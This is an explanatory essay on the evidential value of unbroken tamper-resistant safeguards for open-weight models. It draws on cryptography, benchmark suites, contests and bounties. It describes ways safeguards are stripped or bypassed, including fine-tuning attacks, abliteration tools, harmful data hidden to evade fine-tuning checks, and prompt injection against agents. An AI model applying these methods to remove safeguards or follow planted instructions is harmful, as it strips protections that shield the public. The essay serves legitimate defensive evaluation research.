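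A defense has a serious weakness if the attacker's work grows only in proportion to the defender's. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key and adds almost nothing to the work of legitimate users, so adding 20 bits makes the attack about a million times harder. With a proportional defense, the defender would also have to do about a million times more work. Rosati and colleagues conclude that future defenses will have to rely on something other than slowing down training.

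Ciphers also have much larger security margins than tamper-resistance defenses. When Anthropic's model made the attack on seven-round AES up to 800 times faster, the attack was still far too slow to be practical, so nobody had to change any software. If removing a safeguard cost $2,000, an improvement of the same size would cut that to $2.50. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense that can be broken with a few days of computing on ordinary hardware is not secure in the cryptographic sense.

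A large security margin also lets designers see attacks improving before a defense breaks. Bernstein describes a 2010 proposal for lattice encryption that used dimension 256, with an attack estimated to take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Many papers since then have each removed a few bits of security, including papers in October and December 2025 and February 2026, and designers have responded by moving to much larger dimensions. Some designs still break all at once, as SIKE did. AI defenses have usually failed this way, with reported attack success rates rising from near zero to above 90 percent in the first serious outside test.

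Even within cryptography, some systems deserve more confidence than others. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that designers of ciphers like AES can make them as messy as they like, which leaves an attacker little structure to exploit. A public-key system needs a problem that is hard for everyone except the holder of a secret, and only a few mathematical structures provide one. Green thinks too few people have studied these problems, including the one behind the decades-old RSA system, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

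Tamper-resistant safeguards are closer to public-key systems in this respect, because they have to be selective. The model must stay useful and still learn harmless material from a legitimate user, without learning harmful material from an attacker. A public-key system separates them by who holds the secret, but with downloaded weights, the legitimate user and the attacker have the same file and tools.

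### The attackers of the day

Years of failed attacks show only that the people who tried could not break a defense with the tools they had, and better attackers may come later. HAWK, a proposed signature method for checking who sent a message, survived two rounds of expert review in a NIST competition over two years. An AI model run by Anthropic's researchers then found an attack after about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The attack reduced the work needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The full-size versions remain impractical to attack. Larger keys could restore the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction had been its small size.

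Green says the model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. It didn't need any new mathematics, so the human reviewers could have found the flaw at any time during the two years. Their failure to find it was therefore weaker evidence of security than it had seemed.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed." They do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The newer post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

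In the same statement, the companies defend their search with the argument for informal certification, writing that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. Their discovery also shows the limit of that trust, because the affected systems had survived for as long as they had been in use and were weak the entire time. The US government had already referred to the discoveries in an announcement on December 2, and the companies consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The companies have not published their methods or the exact dates of discovery, so it is unknown how long the public record showed no break while two laboratories and the US government knew of the weaknesses.

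Cryptographers can respond to such news by replacing the algorithm, as the companies are doing, but that does not protect a message that someone recorded years ago and can decrypt once an attack exists. Published weights have the same problem, because copies already in circulation keep whatever safeguard they had on release. A safeguard that nobody could break in 2026 would also have to withstand the attackers of 2030, and a record compiled in 2026 cannot include their attacks.

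The same tools could also make the record more informative. Anthropic expects AI models to examine the many ciphers that have received little human attention, and Green hopes that more intensive attacks will give people real confidence in the problems that survive. Cheap automated attacks could do the same for safeguards if researchers ran them on every published defense and reported failed attacks as well as successful ones. In the imaginary population of 1,000 defenses, the share seriously attacked would then rise toward 100 percent.

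Checking the results would take effort. Anthropic's researchers could confirm the attack on HAWK by running it, but two of them needed nearly a month to convince themselves the AES result was correct. A reported break of a safeguard is more like the HAWK attack because anyone with the checkpoint can repeat it. However, Nasr and colleagues warn that the AI graders that usually score harmful answers can also be fooled.

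## Which defenses get attacked, and how soon

In the imaginary population of 1,000 defenses, the value of a clean record depended heavily on what share of them competent attackers had seriously tried to break. Researchers can estimate that share for real defenses. They can also measure the time between a defense's publication and its first outside attack, which matters because a developer may adopt the defense and publish weights in the meantime.

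### How many defenses an outsider could test

The most thorough count covers defenses against adversarial examples, the altered images that fool classifiers. In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues wanted a large collection of these defenses on which to test AI agents as attackers. They began with almost every paper that researchers had posted to a large public archive in ten years, and narrowed the collection in stages:

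| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Papers in the archive | 612,495 |
| Possibly about adversarial examples, according to a simple text classifier | Just over 10,000 |
| Possibly proposing a defense, according to a language model | 1,652 |
| Certainly proposing a defense, with public code and enough variety | 211 |
| Code that the team could get to run | 46 |

The team accepted many false positives when it sorted papers with a language model, so some of the 1,652 papers probably propose no defense. Missing code explains only part of the fall to 211, because the team also removed similar defenses. Dozens of papers propose variants of adversarial training, and the team kept only a few because an attack on one variant would very likely work on the others.

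In the last stage, Carlini and colleagues tried to run the defenses from the 211 papers that clearly proposed one and linked to its code, and succeeded with only 46, or 22 percent. They gave up on most of the others after a few hours, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. They stress that this does not mean the papers are wrong. Code that does not run still makes an outside attack less likely, because an attacker would have to repair or rebuild the defense before testing it.

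The same team lists thirty-odd peer-reviewed defenses as ineffective, equal to about 14 percent of 211. Some of the thirty may not be among the 211, and the list of breaks may be incomplete, so the comparison is rough. Suppose, though, that attackers have broken 14 of every 100 defenses and that, as in the earlier example, 5 of every 100 are sound. Knowing that a defense is unbroken then raises the chance that it is sound only from 5 percent to 5.8 percent (5 ÷ 86).

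### Which targets attackers choose

Academics get little credit for breaking a single defense, so attack papers usually cover several. This has continued with attacks on language models. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another paper whose attacks bypassed all eight defenses tested.

A researcher who needs several targets will prefer ones that are quick to set up and well enough known that readers will care about the result. In work on open-weight models, that favors a famous defense with a checkpoint to download and a claim precise enough to contradict. TAR has all of these, and at least six outside teams have tested it. They include two teams that published test suites, which are standard collections of attacks and measurements: the *TamperBench* team, and Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in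 *TamperTest*. Other defenses have had much less attention:

| Defense | First published | Known tests by outside teams |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 2024 | Qi and colleagues; Zhang; Rosati, Zeng and colleagues; Kuo and colleagues (on their own copies); *TamperBench*; Dahlgren and Muhamed |
| Representation noising | 2024 | Tamirisa and colleagues; Qi and colleagues |
| SEAM | 2025 | Kuo and colleagues (on their own copies) |
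| ReFAT | 2024 | *TamperBench* |
| Triplet | 2025 | None without an inventor's involvement |
| SpecDef | 2026 | None |
| ART | 2026 | None |

The last two rows, SpecDef and ART, are the clearest examples of methods that only their inventors are known to have tested. SpecDef slows training, and Kuo and colleagues built ART to resist their own weight edit. The lack of outside tests is normal for methods published in 2026, and outsiders may yet test them. Triplet is a less obvious case. The *TamperBench* team tested it, but Samuel Simko, one of the suite's authors, is also the first author of the paper that introduced Triplet. The results are therefore not an outside test, though that doesn't make them wrong, and anyone can repeat them with the suite's public code.

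Careful defenders attract attacks. Qi and colleagues chose to attack representation noising and TAR partly because both teams had been so open about their defenses' limits. A team that makes a vague claim and releases nothing is much harder to refute, and its defense can keep a clean record for years. A formal certifier would refuse to assess a product if the manufacturer didn't supply a sample and a specification, but informal certification has no one in that role.

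Data filtering, which keeps hazardous material out of a model's training data, has been checked in a different way, by separate projects that each filtered their own data. These projects test the idea of filtering more than any one released model. Of those that Casper and colleagues review, two greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, but a third found its version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Outsiders can attack a filtered checkpoint like any other, but to learn whether the method works elsewhere, they would have to train another model from scratch, which costs far more than a fine-tuning attack. The first version of *TamperBench* covers only refusal safeguards, not filtering.

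### How long a defense waits

The delay before TAR's first serious outside attack depends on whether one counts to the end of testing or to publication. Tamirisa and colleagues first posted their paper in August 2024. Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first checkpoint by October 14, less than eleven weeks later, when the TAR team announced a corrected one. Qi and colleagues published their results in December, four months after the defense appeared. The TAR team then narrowed its claim in the 2025 conference version. A developer who read the original paper in November 2024 would have found no published outside attack, although Qi and colleagues already had evidence that the first checkpoint was weak.

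Other defenses have less complete dates:

| Defense | First posted | First outside test made public | First outside break made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation noising | May 2024 | August 2024 at the earliest | December 2024, after seven months |
| TAR | August 2024 | December 2024 | December 2024, after four months |
| SEAM | 2025 | May 2026, after 5 to 16 months | None confirmed |
| ReFAT | September 2024 | 2026 | None confirmed |

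The earliest candidate test of representation noising came from the TAR team, which compared it with its own method. The team used harmful data from an unfamiliar source, and Rosati and colleagues had already admitted that the defense was weak against such data, so the result was not a break. Kuo and colleagues attacked rebuilt copies of SEAM with methods that its claim did not cover, so SEAM has no confirmed break. The *TamperBench* team measured how harmful a model defended with ReFAT became under a standard set of attacks, but did not check the result against the inventors' own claim.

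Two confirmed breaks are too few to say what delay is typical. The table also favors short delays, because a delay can only be measured once it has ended. Suppose researchers published ten defenses two years ago, and outsiders broke four of them after 4, 7, 8 and 13 months. The average delay among those four is

(4 + 7 + 8 + 13) ÷ 4 = 8 months

but the other six have waited 24 months and are still waiting. The typical defense in this group has therefore gone the full two years without a break, and nobody can tell from these dates which of the six are strong and which nobody has tried. A developer who waits eight months before adopting a new defense, in the belief that attackers would have found any flaw by then, has misread the average. Organized review doesn't remove the problem either, as the 12 post-quantum submissions that failed only after NIST's first round showed.

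### How soon altered models appear

People who want a model without safeguards work faster than researchers do. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, describes abliteration, a common method that directly changes a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 such models at the time of the report, up from about 600 in 2024. Free software can now make the change in a few minutes.

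Counts of "uncensored" models depend on what they include. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separates altered models from the copies others made of them. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies suited to ordinary computers. Merged models and harmful datasets bring the total to 12,360 entries.

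None of these counts measures the time from a model's release to its first altered copy, but the pace of production gives some idea. One producer altered models from 72 different families in 79 days. According to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 altered originals a month from January 2024 to October 2025. At that rate, they would have published roughly 350 in the four months between TAR's appearance and the first published break. Few if any of those models probably had a tamper-resistant safeguard, since developers hardly ever report training for one. The figure shows how routinely people remove ordinary safeguards, but it isn't evidence that anyone defeated TAR.

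The data from 10a Labs also show how abruptly a known method can come into wide use. Researchers had described abliteration by 2024, but using it took some knowledge of a model's internal workings. Software that required almost no such knowledge appeared in November 2025, and producers used it to make 132 altered models that month, more than half of the month's originals. Over the following months, total output rose to about 338 originals a month, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

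A published break may therefore have little effect on misuse for a year and a large effect a month later, once somebody packages it as a tool. By then it is too late to withdraw the vulnerable models. Other users repackage each altered model 2.4 times on average, under separate accounts and on separate sites, so removing the original leaves the copies in place.

### The same attacks on every model

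A test suite can reduce the unevenness by applying the same attacks to many models, including those whose defenses no attack paper would target. The first version of *TamperBench* covers 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five are defended versions of the same Llama model, and the team downloaded the inventors' released weights, which avoids the doubts about Kuo and colleagues' copies. The five defenses are TAR; ReFAT, which simulates attacks on refusal during training; circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal processing behind harmful answers; Triplet, an extension of circuit breaking; and LAT (latent adversarial training), which disturbs the model's internal representations during training.

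The team used nine attacks. Two imitate users who accidentally damage a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Six use harmful data, either openly or mixed in small amounts into mostly harmless data. Other researchers designed the mixing technique to get past the checks of companies that sell fine-tuning. The ninth changes the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing its weights.

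For each pairing of a model and an attack, the software ran 40 trials with different training settings, for a total of 21 × 9 × 40 = 7,560 trials. The team then kept the most harmful result among the trials that lowered the model's score by no more than 10 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. This imitates an attacker who tries many recipes and wants a model that still works. It is also much more likely to find a weakness than a single run. An attack that succeeds in 5 percent of trials has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 40 independent trials.

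StrongREJECT measured harm by scoring each answer from 0 to 1 on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the score above 0.68 without much loss of ability. Three attacks that hide harmful examples among harmless ones usually did the most damage. In 14 of the 21 models, LoRA, the less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that had defeated TAR, did at least as much harm as training all the weights on the same harmful data. Fine-tuning on harmless data also tended to raise harmfulness.

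The limit on lost ability made a large difference to the results. Without it, the MMLU-Pro score of the most harmful version of the ReFAT model fell from 40 percent to 0. That model complied with harmful requests but could no longer answer ordinary questions, so it would probably have been little help to anyone planning harm. Without the limit, the attack would have counted as a success.

### How much the defended models gained

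Among the five defended models, Triplet and TAR became less harmful than the undefended Llama model when attacked, in different ways:

| Model | Average harm score over the malicious attacks | Worst harm score | MMLU-Pro before any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 0.77 | 0.88 | 44% |
| Triplet | 0.52 | 0.87 | 44% |
| TAR | Not given in the text | 0.67 | 16% |

The team reports the defended models' scores as differences from the undefended model's, and the table subtracts them. Triplet lowered the average by a quarter of a point, so an attacker who chose a method at random would often get a less harmful model. Its worst score was almost the same as the undefended model's, so an attacker who could try all the methods would still get an almost equally harmful model.

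TAR's worst score was much better, but it scored 16 percent on a test where guessing among ten options gives about 10 percent. The team attributes eight points of the loss to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. Because StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague or unconvincing answers, some of TAR's apparent safety may just be the incoherence that Qi and colleagues had found. TAR's worst score also conflicts with another figure in the same paper, which puts the worst score above 0.77 for every model with more than a billion weights.

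The measurements are noisier than two decimal places suggest. To save computing, the team measured ability on only 140 MMLU-Pro questions. A model whose true score is 44 percent could easily score anywhere from 36 to 52, so a 10 percent limit on lost ability will sometimes pass a damaged model and fail a healthy one. Picking the most harmful of 40 trials makes damaged models that pass by chance more likely to end up in the results. The team also tested its defenses on only one base model, and it used attack settings from earlier research instead of designing attacks for each defense.

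*TamperBench* first stated in its abstract that Triplet "emerges as a leading alignment-stage defense," meaning a defense that developers install before release, although the paper concluded that existing models and defenses give no durable protection. The version for the 2026 KDD conference on data mining adds seven defenses that the team rebuilt and reports that defenses largely fail, with a worst score above 0.74 for every model. But FAR.AI, a laboratory that helped build the suite, still has the earlier abstract on its *TamperBench* web page, so readers there will find the recommendation of Triplet.

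### Measuring the whole attack

Most evaluations measure a model before an attack and again afterward. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that this hides how long a safeguard lasted, since a model that holds for 400 steps resists better than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally harmful. Their suite tests models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and combines two scores. Safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. At step *t*,

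resistance(*t*) = safety(*t*) × capability(*t*)

and the overall score is the area under this curve, which amounts to an average over the attack. They multiply the two scores so that a model cannot do well by being safe and useless.

An invented case shows the difference this makes. Two models have a capability of 0.6 throughout. Safety is 0.75 while the safeguard holds, which is what guessing on WMDP would give, and 0.35 once it has failed. Resistance is therefore 0.45 before the failure and 0.21 after it. Over 500 steps, the two averages are

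fails at step 400: (400 × 0.45 + 100 × 0.21) ÷ 500 = 0.40

fails at step 50: (50 × 0.45 + 450 × 0.21) ÷ 500 = 0.23

although both models finish at 0.21.

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models with four attacks adapted from the TAR paper. TAR came last, with a score reported as 0.145 in their table and 0.161 in their text. Its average safety was 0.917, equivalent to answering only 8 percent of the biosecurity questions correctly. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the model must often have failed to pick any valid option. Its average capability was 0.144, also below the score from guessing on most of the test questions.

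The ranking is less reliable as a guide to the other models. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no tamper-resistance training, ranked first with a score of 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully made training data may explain this. But a model that never learned much biology also gets a high safety score, so the suite cannot distinguish a safeguard that survived an attack from a model that never had the knowledge. LAT ranked as the best defense for Llama models, scoring 0.321 against 0.316 for an undefended model. The gap is tiny for tests of 100 questions each, and the undefended model was a later version of Llama than the one the defenses protected.

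LAT performed best in one suite and Triplet in the other, partly because Dahlgren and Muhamed did not test Triplet. The suites also measured different safeguards, knowledge in one and refusal in the other. A developer who consulted only one suite would get a clear recommendation, but it would depend largely on which suite they chose.

Averaging over the whole attack also favors the defender. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models sometimes recover for a while during fine-tuning and then get worse again. An attacker can save the model at regular intervals and keep the best version, so peak performance matters more than the average.

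### Whether AI agents can attack every new defense

Both suites apply known attacks. An adaptive attack requires someone who understands the particular defense, and few people do. If AI agents could carry out adaptive attacks, attackers would no longer need a reason to pick one defense over another.

In 2025, the agents were not good enough. Carlini and colleagues gave theirs 51 working implementations of defenses for image classifiers, drawn from the 46 papers they could reproduce. They counted an attack as successful if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half. The best agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded against 11 of the 51, or 21 percent. Because the agent worked through each attack in four steps, the team could see where it failed:

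| Step | Defenses for which the agent completed it |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 of 51 |
| Calculate gradients through it | 22 |
| Carry out a simple one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a full attack of many steps | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first step, before the agent had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the old first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not have. Giving an agent a paper describing how human researchers had broken the defense did not significantly help, which also suggests that the agents lacked programming skill more than ideas.

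Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and AI models have since become much better at programming and at finding flaws, as the 2026 attack on HAWK showed. The 21 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of what an agent could do now. The kind of failure that stopped the 2025 agents at the first step has probably become less common by the largest margin.

The cost of the AI model was not the obstacle to attacking more defenses. Carlini and colleagues paid between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. Even at the higher price, an attempt on all 1,652 papers that may have proposed a defense would cost about $6,200, excluding the computers that run the attacks and the labor of getting old code to work.

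By late 2026, researchers in neighboring fields were routinely using automated attackers. *APEX* (2026) tests defenses for AI agents that use outside tools. An attacker can mislead these agents by putting hostile instructions in the material they read. GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and improved them separately against each defense, using feedback from the defended agent. In the November study of web agents, which act on what they see on a web page, the automated attacker could query each defended agent for up to ten rounds and received the defense's explanations, if any, as feedback. According to the study, earlier tests of web-agent defenses were narrower. The developers of one defense had tried a single fixed instruction, and those of another had not considered tailored attacks.

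These experiments concern hostile instructions, and attacks on weights are in some ways harder to automate. An attacker can test a new instruction almost immediately, but testing a new attack on the weights may require a fine-tuning run and an evaluation. The *TamperBench* procedure takes 9 × 40 = 360 trials for one model. An agent that designed a new attack for each defense would need many trials for each idea, and somebody would have to pay for the hardware. On the other hand, researchers would not need to find working code, because a released checkpoint in a standard format usually runs as it is.

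Failed attacks by agents would be harder to interpret than successful ones. If everyone attacked with the same few AI models, the attempts would share those models' blind spots. A defender could also run the agent privately, patch the defense each time it broke, and publish only the version that survived. An outside group would therefore have to run the agent and report every result, including which defenses would not run.

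Automated attacks would also shorten the wait for everyone. For TAR, the wait until outsiders finished testing its first checkpoint was at most just under eleven weeks. An agent could start on the day a developer released a defended model. Anyone with the weights could run one, so the first person to get a result might not intend to publish it.

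## Prizes for breaking a safeguard

Few researchers gain anything by attacking one particular defense, and those who try and fail rarely report it. A sponsor who offers money might change that. There are several ways to pay for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail:

| Arrangement | What the sponsor pays for | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming contract | The attackers' time, whether or not they succeed | After the agreed hours |
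| Bounty | Every flaw that meets published criteria | When the sponsor closes the program |
| One-off contest | The best entries | On a fixed date |
| Standing prize | The first success at a stated goal | When someone wins |

Schneier's client bought the 40-hour cipher review under a contract. Other programs often mix these arrangements. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets the model to answer all five questions in a biology safety test without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program ongoing and raised the reward to $50,000. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that the company can pay more for ordinary security flaws, up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical ones.

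### Schneier's objections to cracking contests

Companies in the 1990s often offered a large prize to anyone who could break their product, then cited the unclaimed prize as proof of security. In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) gave three reasons to disregard such claims.

Bruce Schneier thought the rules of cracking contests were usually unfair. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything except the secret key, and they count any weakness they find as a result. Contest sponsors often withheld the algorithm and paid only for a complete break. In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to decrypt it. Nobody won, although cryptographers repeatedly broke the cipher by other methods.

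Schneier also objected that nobody controls the analysis. Ten people who each work 100 hours may not have done 1,000 hours of analysis, because they may all have tried the same attacks, and some may not have been competent.

Schneier's last objection was economic. At $125 an hour, which he considered a conservative rate for a competent cryptanalyst, $10,000 pays for 80 hours, too little time even to read through the code. A prize of $100,000 pays for 20 weeks, which he still thought too short for a thorough job. The contestant may also find nothing, lose to someone faster, or face a sponsor who refuses to pay. He concluded that good analysts are better off doing paid work or analyzing systems whose flaws would make a publishable paper.

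*Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, a reply on the cypherpunks cryptography and privacy mailing list, added a fourth objection, that "a breaker is not likely to tell" because waiting until the product ships and then using the flaw can pay far better than the prize. This problem is worse for open-weight models, because a developer who publishes weights after nobody claims a prize cannot recall them, while a company can often patch a product after it ships.

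Sponsors and attackers may also disagree about who won. In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, an industry group, offered $10,000 to anyone who could strip its copy-protection technologies from sample songs. In *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*, Schneier (2001) reports that researchers claimed to have broken four of the six technologies, while the group admitted to only two. He asked why anyone should trust the remaining technologies even if the group was right.

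### The Twofish prize

Schneier objected to some prizes, but his own team offered $10,000 for the best outside criticism of Twofish, a cipher he helped design. Twofish was one of the fifteen candidates to become AES. The designers had published the whole algorithm, and entrants did not have to decrypt a file or meet a fixed definition of a break. The best attack found during the first round of the AES evaluation would win, even if it fell far short of breaking the cipher.

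Fauzan Mirza and Sean Murphy won the contest, according to the designers' page *$10,000 Twofish Cryptanalysis Contest*. Their paper made an observation about the key schedule, the part of a cipher that derives many working keys from the user's single key. If the prize had required a complete break, they would have won nothing, and the designers might never have received the analysis.

The prize money was probably not the main attraction, since by Schneier's own arithmetic it covered two weeks of work. Cryptographers already had a reason to study Twofish because the US government might have adopted it. Schneier makes the same point about the company RSA's prizes for factoring large numbers, which worked because researchers already wanted to factor them. A prize for breaking TAR could benefit from similar interest, but a prize for breaking an obscure defense would have to attract attackers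 almost entirely with money.

### What AI contests have found

Nasr and colleagues, who broke 12 published defenses, included a contest in their study. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 by trying to mislead AI agents with hostile instructions hidden in material the agents read. The contestants beat all 40 challenges, which covered ten models and five defenses.

Some of the challenges were hard for a typical contestant. One defense repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, to keep the model on task. With this defense, only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded. At a rate of 0.2 percent, the chance that 300 independent submissions all fail is

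0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

so a smaller contest would more likely than not have ended without a winner, even though the defense could be beaten.

The number of contestants also overstated how much analysis took place, as Schneier had warned. Nasr and colleagues compared humans with an automated search on 29 scenarios, and only three people attempted all of them. The best of the three succeeded in 75 percent of the scenarios, compared with 69 percent for the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The humans' perfect collective score counts a scenario as beaten if any one person beat it.

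Contest rules affect what people look for. A successful prompt earned 5,000 points minus one for every token, and the shortest in each challenge won $200, so contestants had a reason to shorten prompts that already worked. Instructions have a similar effect. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which they varied only the instructions to an AI attacker. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. The team calls the coverage of risks "a design decision rather than a discovery." These experiments involved prompts, not tampering, but a sponsor that announces nobody won a prize should also publish what it told contestants to do.

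Breaks were cheap in the contests with the most skilled players. Gray Swan, an AI security company, published results for the top ten players in a contest it ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Together they made 8,955 breaks and won about $53,700, or roughly $6 per break. The top five each made 924 breaks, which suggests that they had run out of targets.

### The gpt-oss contest

OpenAI held a much larger contest for an open-weight model. On August 5, 2025, the day it published gpt-oss, the company offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in the smaller version, gpt-oss-20b (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). Contestants had three weeks. Ten winners were to receive $50,000 each, according to *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), a participant's copy of the rules.

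The same copy allowed any method except retraining the model or altering its weights. Contestants could download and inspect the weights, but they could not tamper with them in the ways that release makes possible. The scoring would have discouraged such tampering anyway, because judges gave points for novelty and none for repeating a known vulnerability.

MCML, a German research center, reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 teams in its announcement *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). With 600 entries, the average payout was about $830, less than seven hours' pay at Schneier's 1998 rate. Many entrants must have had other motives, such as curiosity or reputation. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, the participant ndurner praises an entry showing that gpt-oss could mistake text in a user's message for its own reasoning about policy. The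 weakness also affected o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models.

In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest but asked who decides what counts as evidence and whether the findings lead to real changes. Three of the seven judges came from OpenAI.

OpenAI had tested tampering itself before releasing gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI staff fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still fell short of o3, one of the company's closed models. This was evidence that gpt-oss was not dangerous enough to matter without safeguards, but it did not show that the safeguards were hard to remove.

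### No known prize for tampering

As of December 2026, there is no known prize for defeating a tamper-resistant safeguard. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted 16 competitions this year, and none of their titles mentions tampering or safeguards (NeurIPS, 2026). The AI security company Gray Swan relaunched its red teaming contest in October with $300,000 in prizes, but the money is for jailbreaking models (Kahn, 2026).

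A few contests come close to offering prizes for breaking a safeguard. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, a shared challenge for language researchers, entrants built methods for unlearning sensitive information. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* gave entrants model checkpoints with hidden malicious behavior and asked them to recover clean output. It scored entries on both the attack success rate and performance on ordinary tasks.

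*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* has the most useful contest rules for this purpose. Its organizers published seven small models that look statistically alike and hid a trigger sentence in one of them. Anyone who found the sentence could prove it by showing that it worked, so nobody had to trust the organizers' judgment. Before the launch, they also published a cryptographic commitment to the answer, so they could not change it later.

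### What an unclaimed prize implies

Suppose a sponsor offers $20,000 for breaking a safeguard, and a year passes without a claim. It is tempting to conclude that a break costs more than $20,000. But a contestant will consider the chance of collecting the money:

chance of winning = chance of success × chance of being first × chance of being paid

If these are 50, 50 and 80 percent, the chance of winning is 20 percent. Someone who cares only about the money will then spend at most

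0.20 × $20,000 = $4,000

which is 32 hours at Schneier's rate. If a break would take $6,000 of work, this person never starts. The prize goes unclaimed, although the break would have cost less than a third of it.

The lack of a reported break therefore suggests only that people who knew about the prize, cared about the money and would have reported a success expected a break to cost more than about $4,000. To support a claim that a break costs at least $100,000, a sponsor offering the same odds would need a prize of $500,000, as much as OpenAI's entire prize fund for gpt-oss.

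Even a large prize cannot reveal much about people who would rather keep a break secret. A criminal group for whom an altered model is worth $50,000 has no reason to give up the method for $20,000. It may prefer that the prize go unclaimed, because the developer will then be more confident about publishing the weights.

An unclaimed prize is more informative if the sponsor asks contestants to register and record what they tried. Ten registered teams that used different methods and failed are much better evidence than an offer that perhaps nobody took up. Private programs can give outsiders less information. Participants in OpenAI's biology program sign a nondisclosure agreement, so the public may not know whether anyone has won.

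A sponsor can also raise the prize in steps. If nobody claims $20,000 but someone claims $40,000, the prize needed to draw out a successful attack is roughly between the two. A contestant who already has a successful attack might wait for a larger prize, but would risk a rival claiming it first. The organizers of the backdoor challenge doubled their reward every day.

### A bounty for a tamper-resistant checkpoint

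Earlier contests suggest how a sponsor might design a bounty for a checkpoint from which a developer has tried to remove hazardous knowledge. Entrants should be able to use any kind of tampering or prompting, since the FEAL prize showed that a contest proves little when its rules exclude the methods that work. The sponsor should also publish the defense's code and training method, as the Twofish designers published their algorithm. The sponsor can first run the nine attacks in *TamperBench* and offer the prize only for new ones.

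**A machine should be able to verify a win.** Entrants would submit a recipe, meaning the code and data that produce the altered model, and the sponsor would run it on the original checkpoint. The altered model would then answer secret multiple-choice questions in several formats, because the first TAR checkpoint appeared to lack knowledge when tested in one format but not in another. If the defended model scores 25 percent and the undefended one 70, the altered model might have to score 47.5, halfway between them. One success should be enough. The sponsor would start with the entrant's random seed and try others if hardware differences made the first run fail. If a recipe works one time in five, ten runs would have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one success.

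Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret questions beforehand would prevent the sponsor from replacing them with harder ones. Entrants would still need a way to appeal the results of an automatic check. Nasr and colleagues used an automatic check in their contest, found that it sometimes failed, and brought in human judges for disputed entries. Their automated attackers also learned to raise a score by making the model repeat a phrase, which showed nothing about the defense.

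Nobody should have to restore a model's knowledge of biological weapons to win a prize, and a harmless subject can stand in for it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as the substitute when they tested a defense that suppresses a subject during a model's initial training. They measured how much medical text an attacker had to fine-tune the model on before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. For a model with a billion weights, the defense required more than twenty times as much text as filtering the training data alone. A bounty could use the same measure, since software can count the text.

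The defense may work better on a harmless substitute, such as medicine, than on weapons, in which case an unclaimed prize would lead the sponsor to overestimate how well weapons knowledge is protected. A recipe that wins on the harmless subject may also be dangerous. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned TAR on ordinary biology text, the model sometimes recovered its knowledge of chemical security and cybersecurity as well. The sponsor would have to treat a winning recipe as sensitive until it had tested what else the recipe restored.

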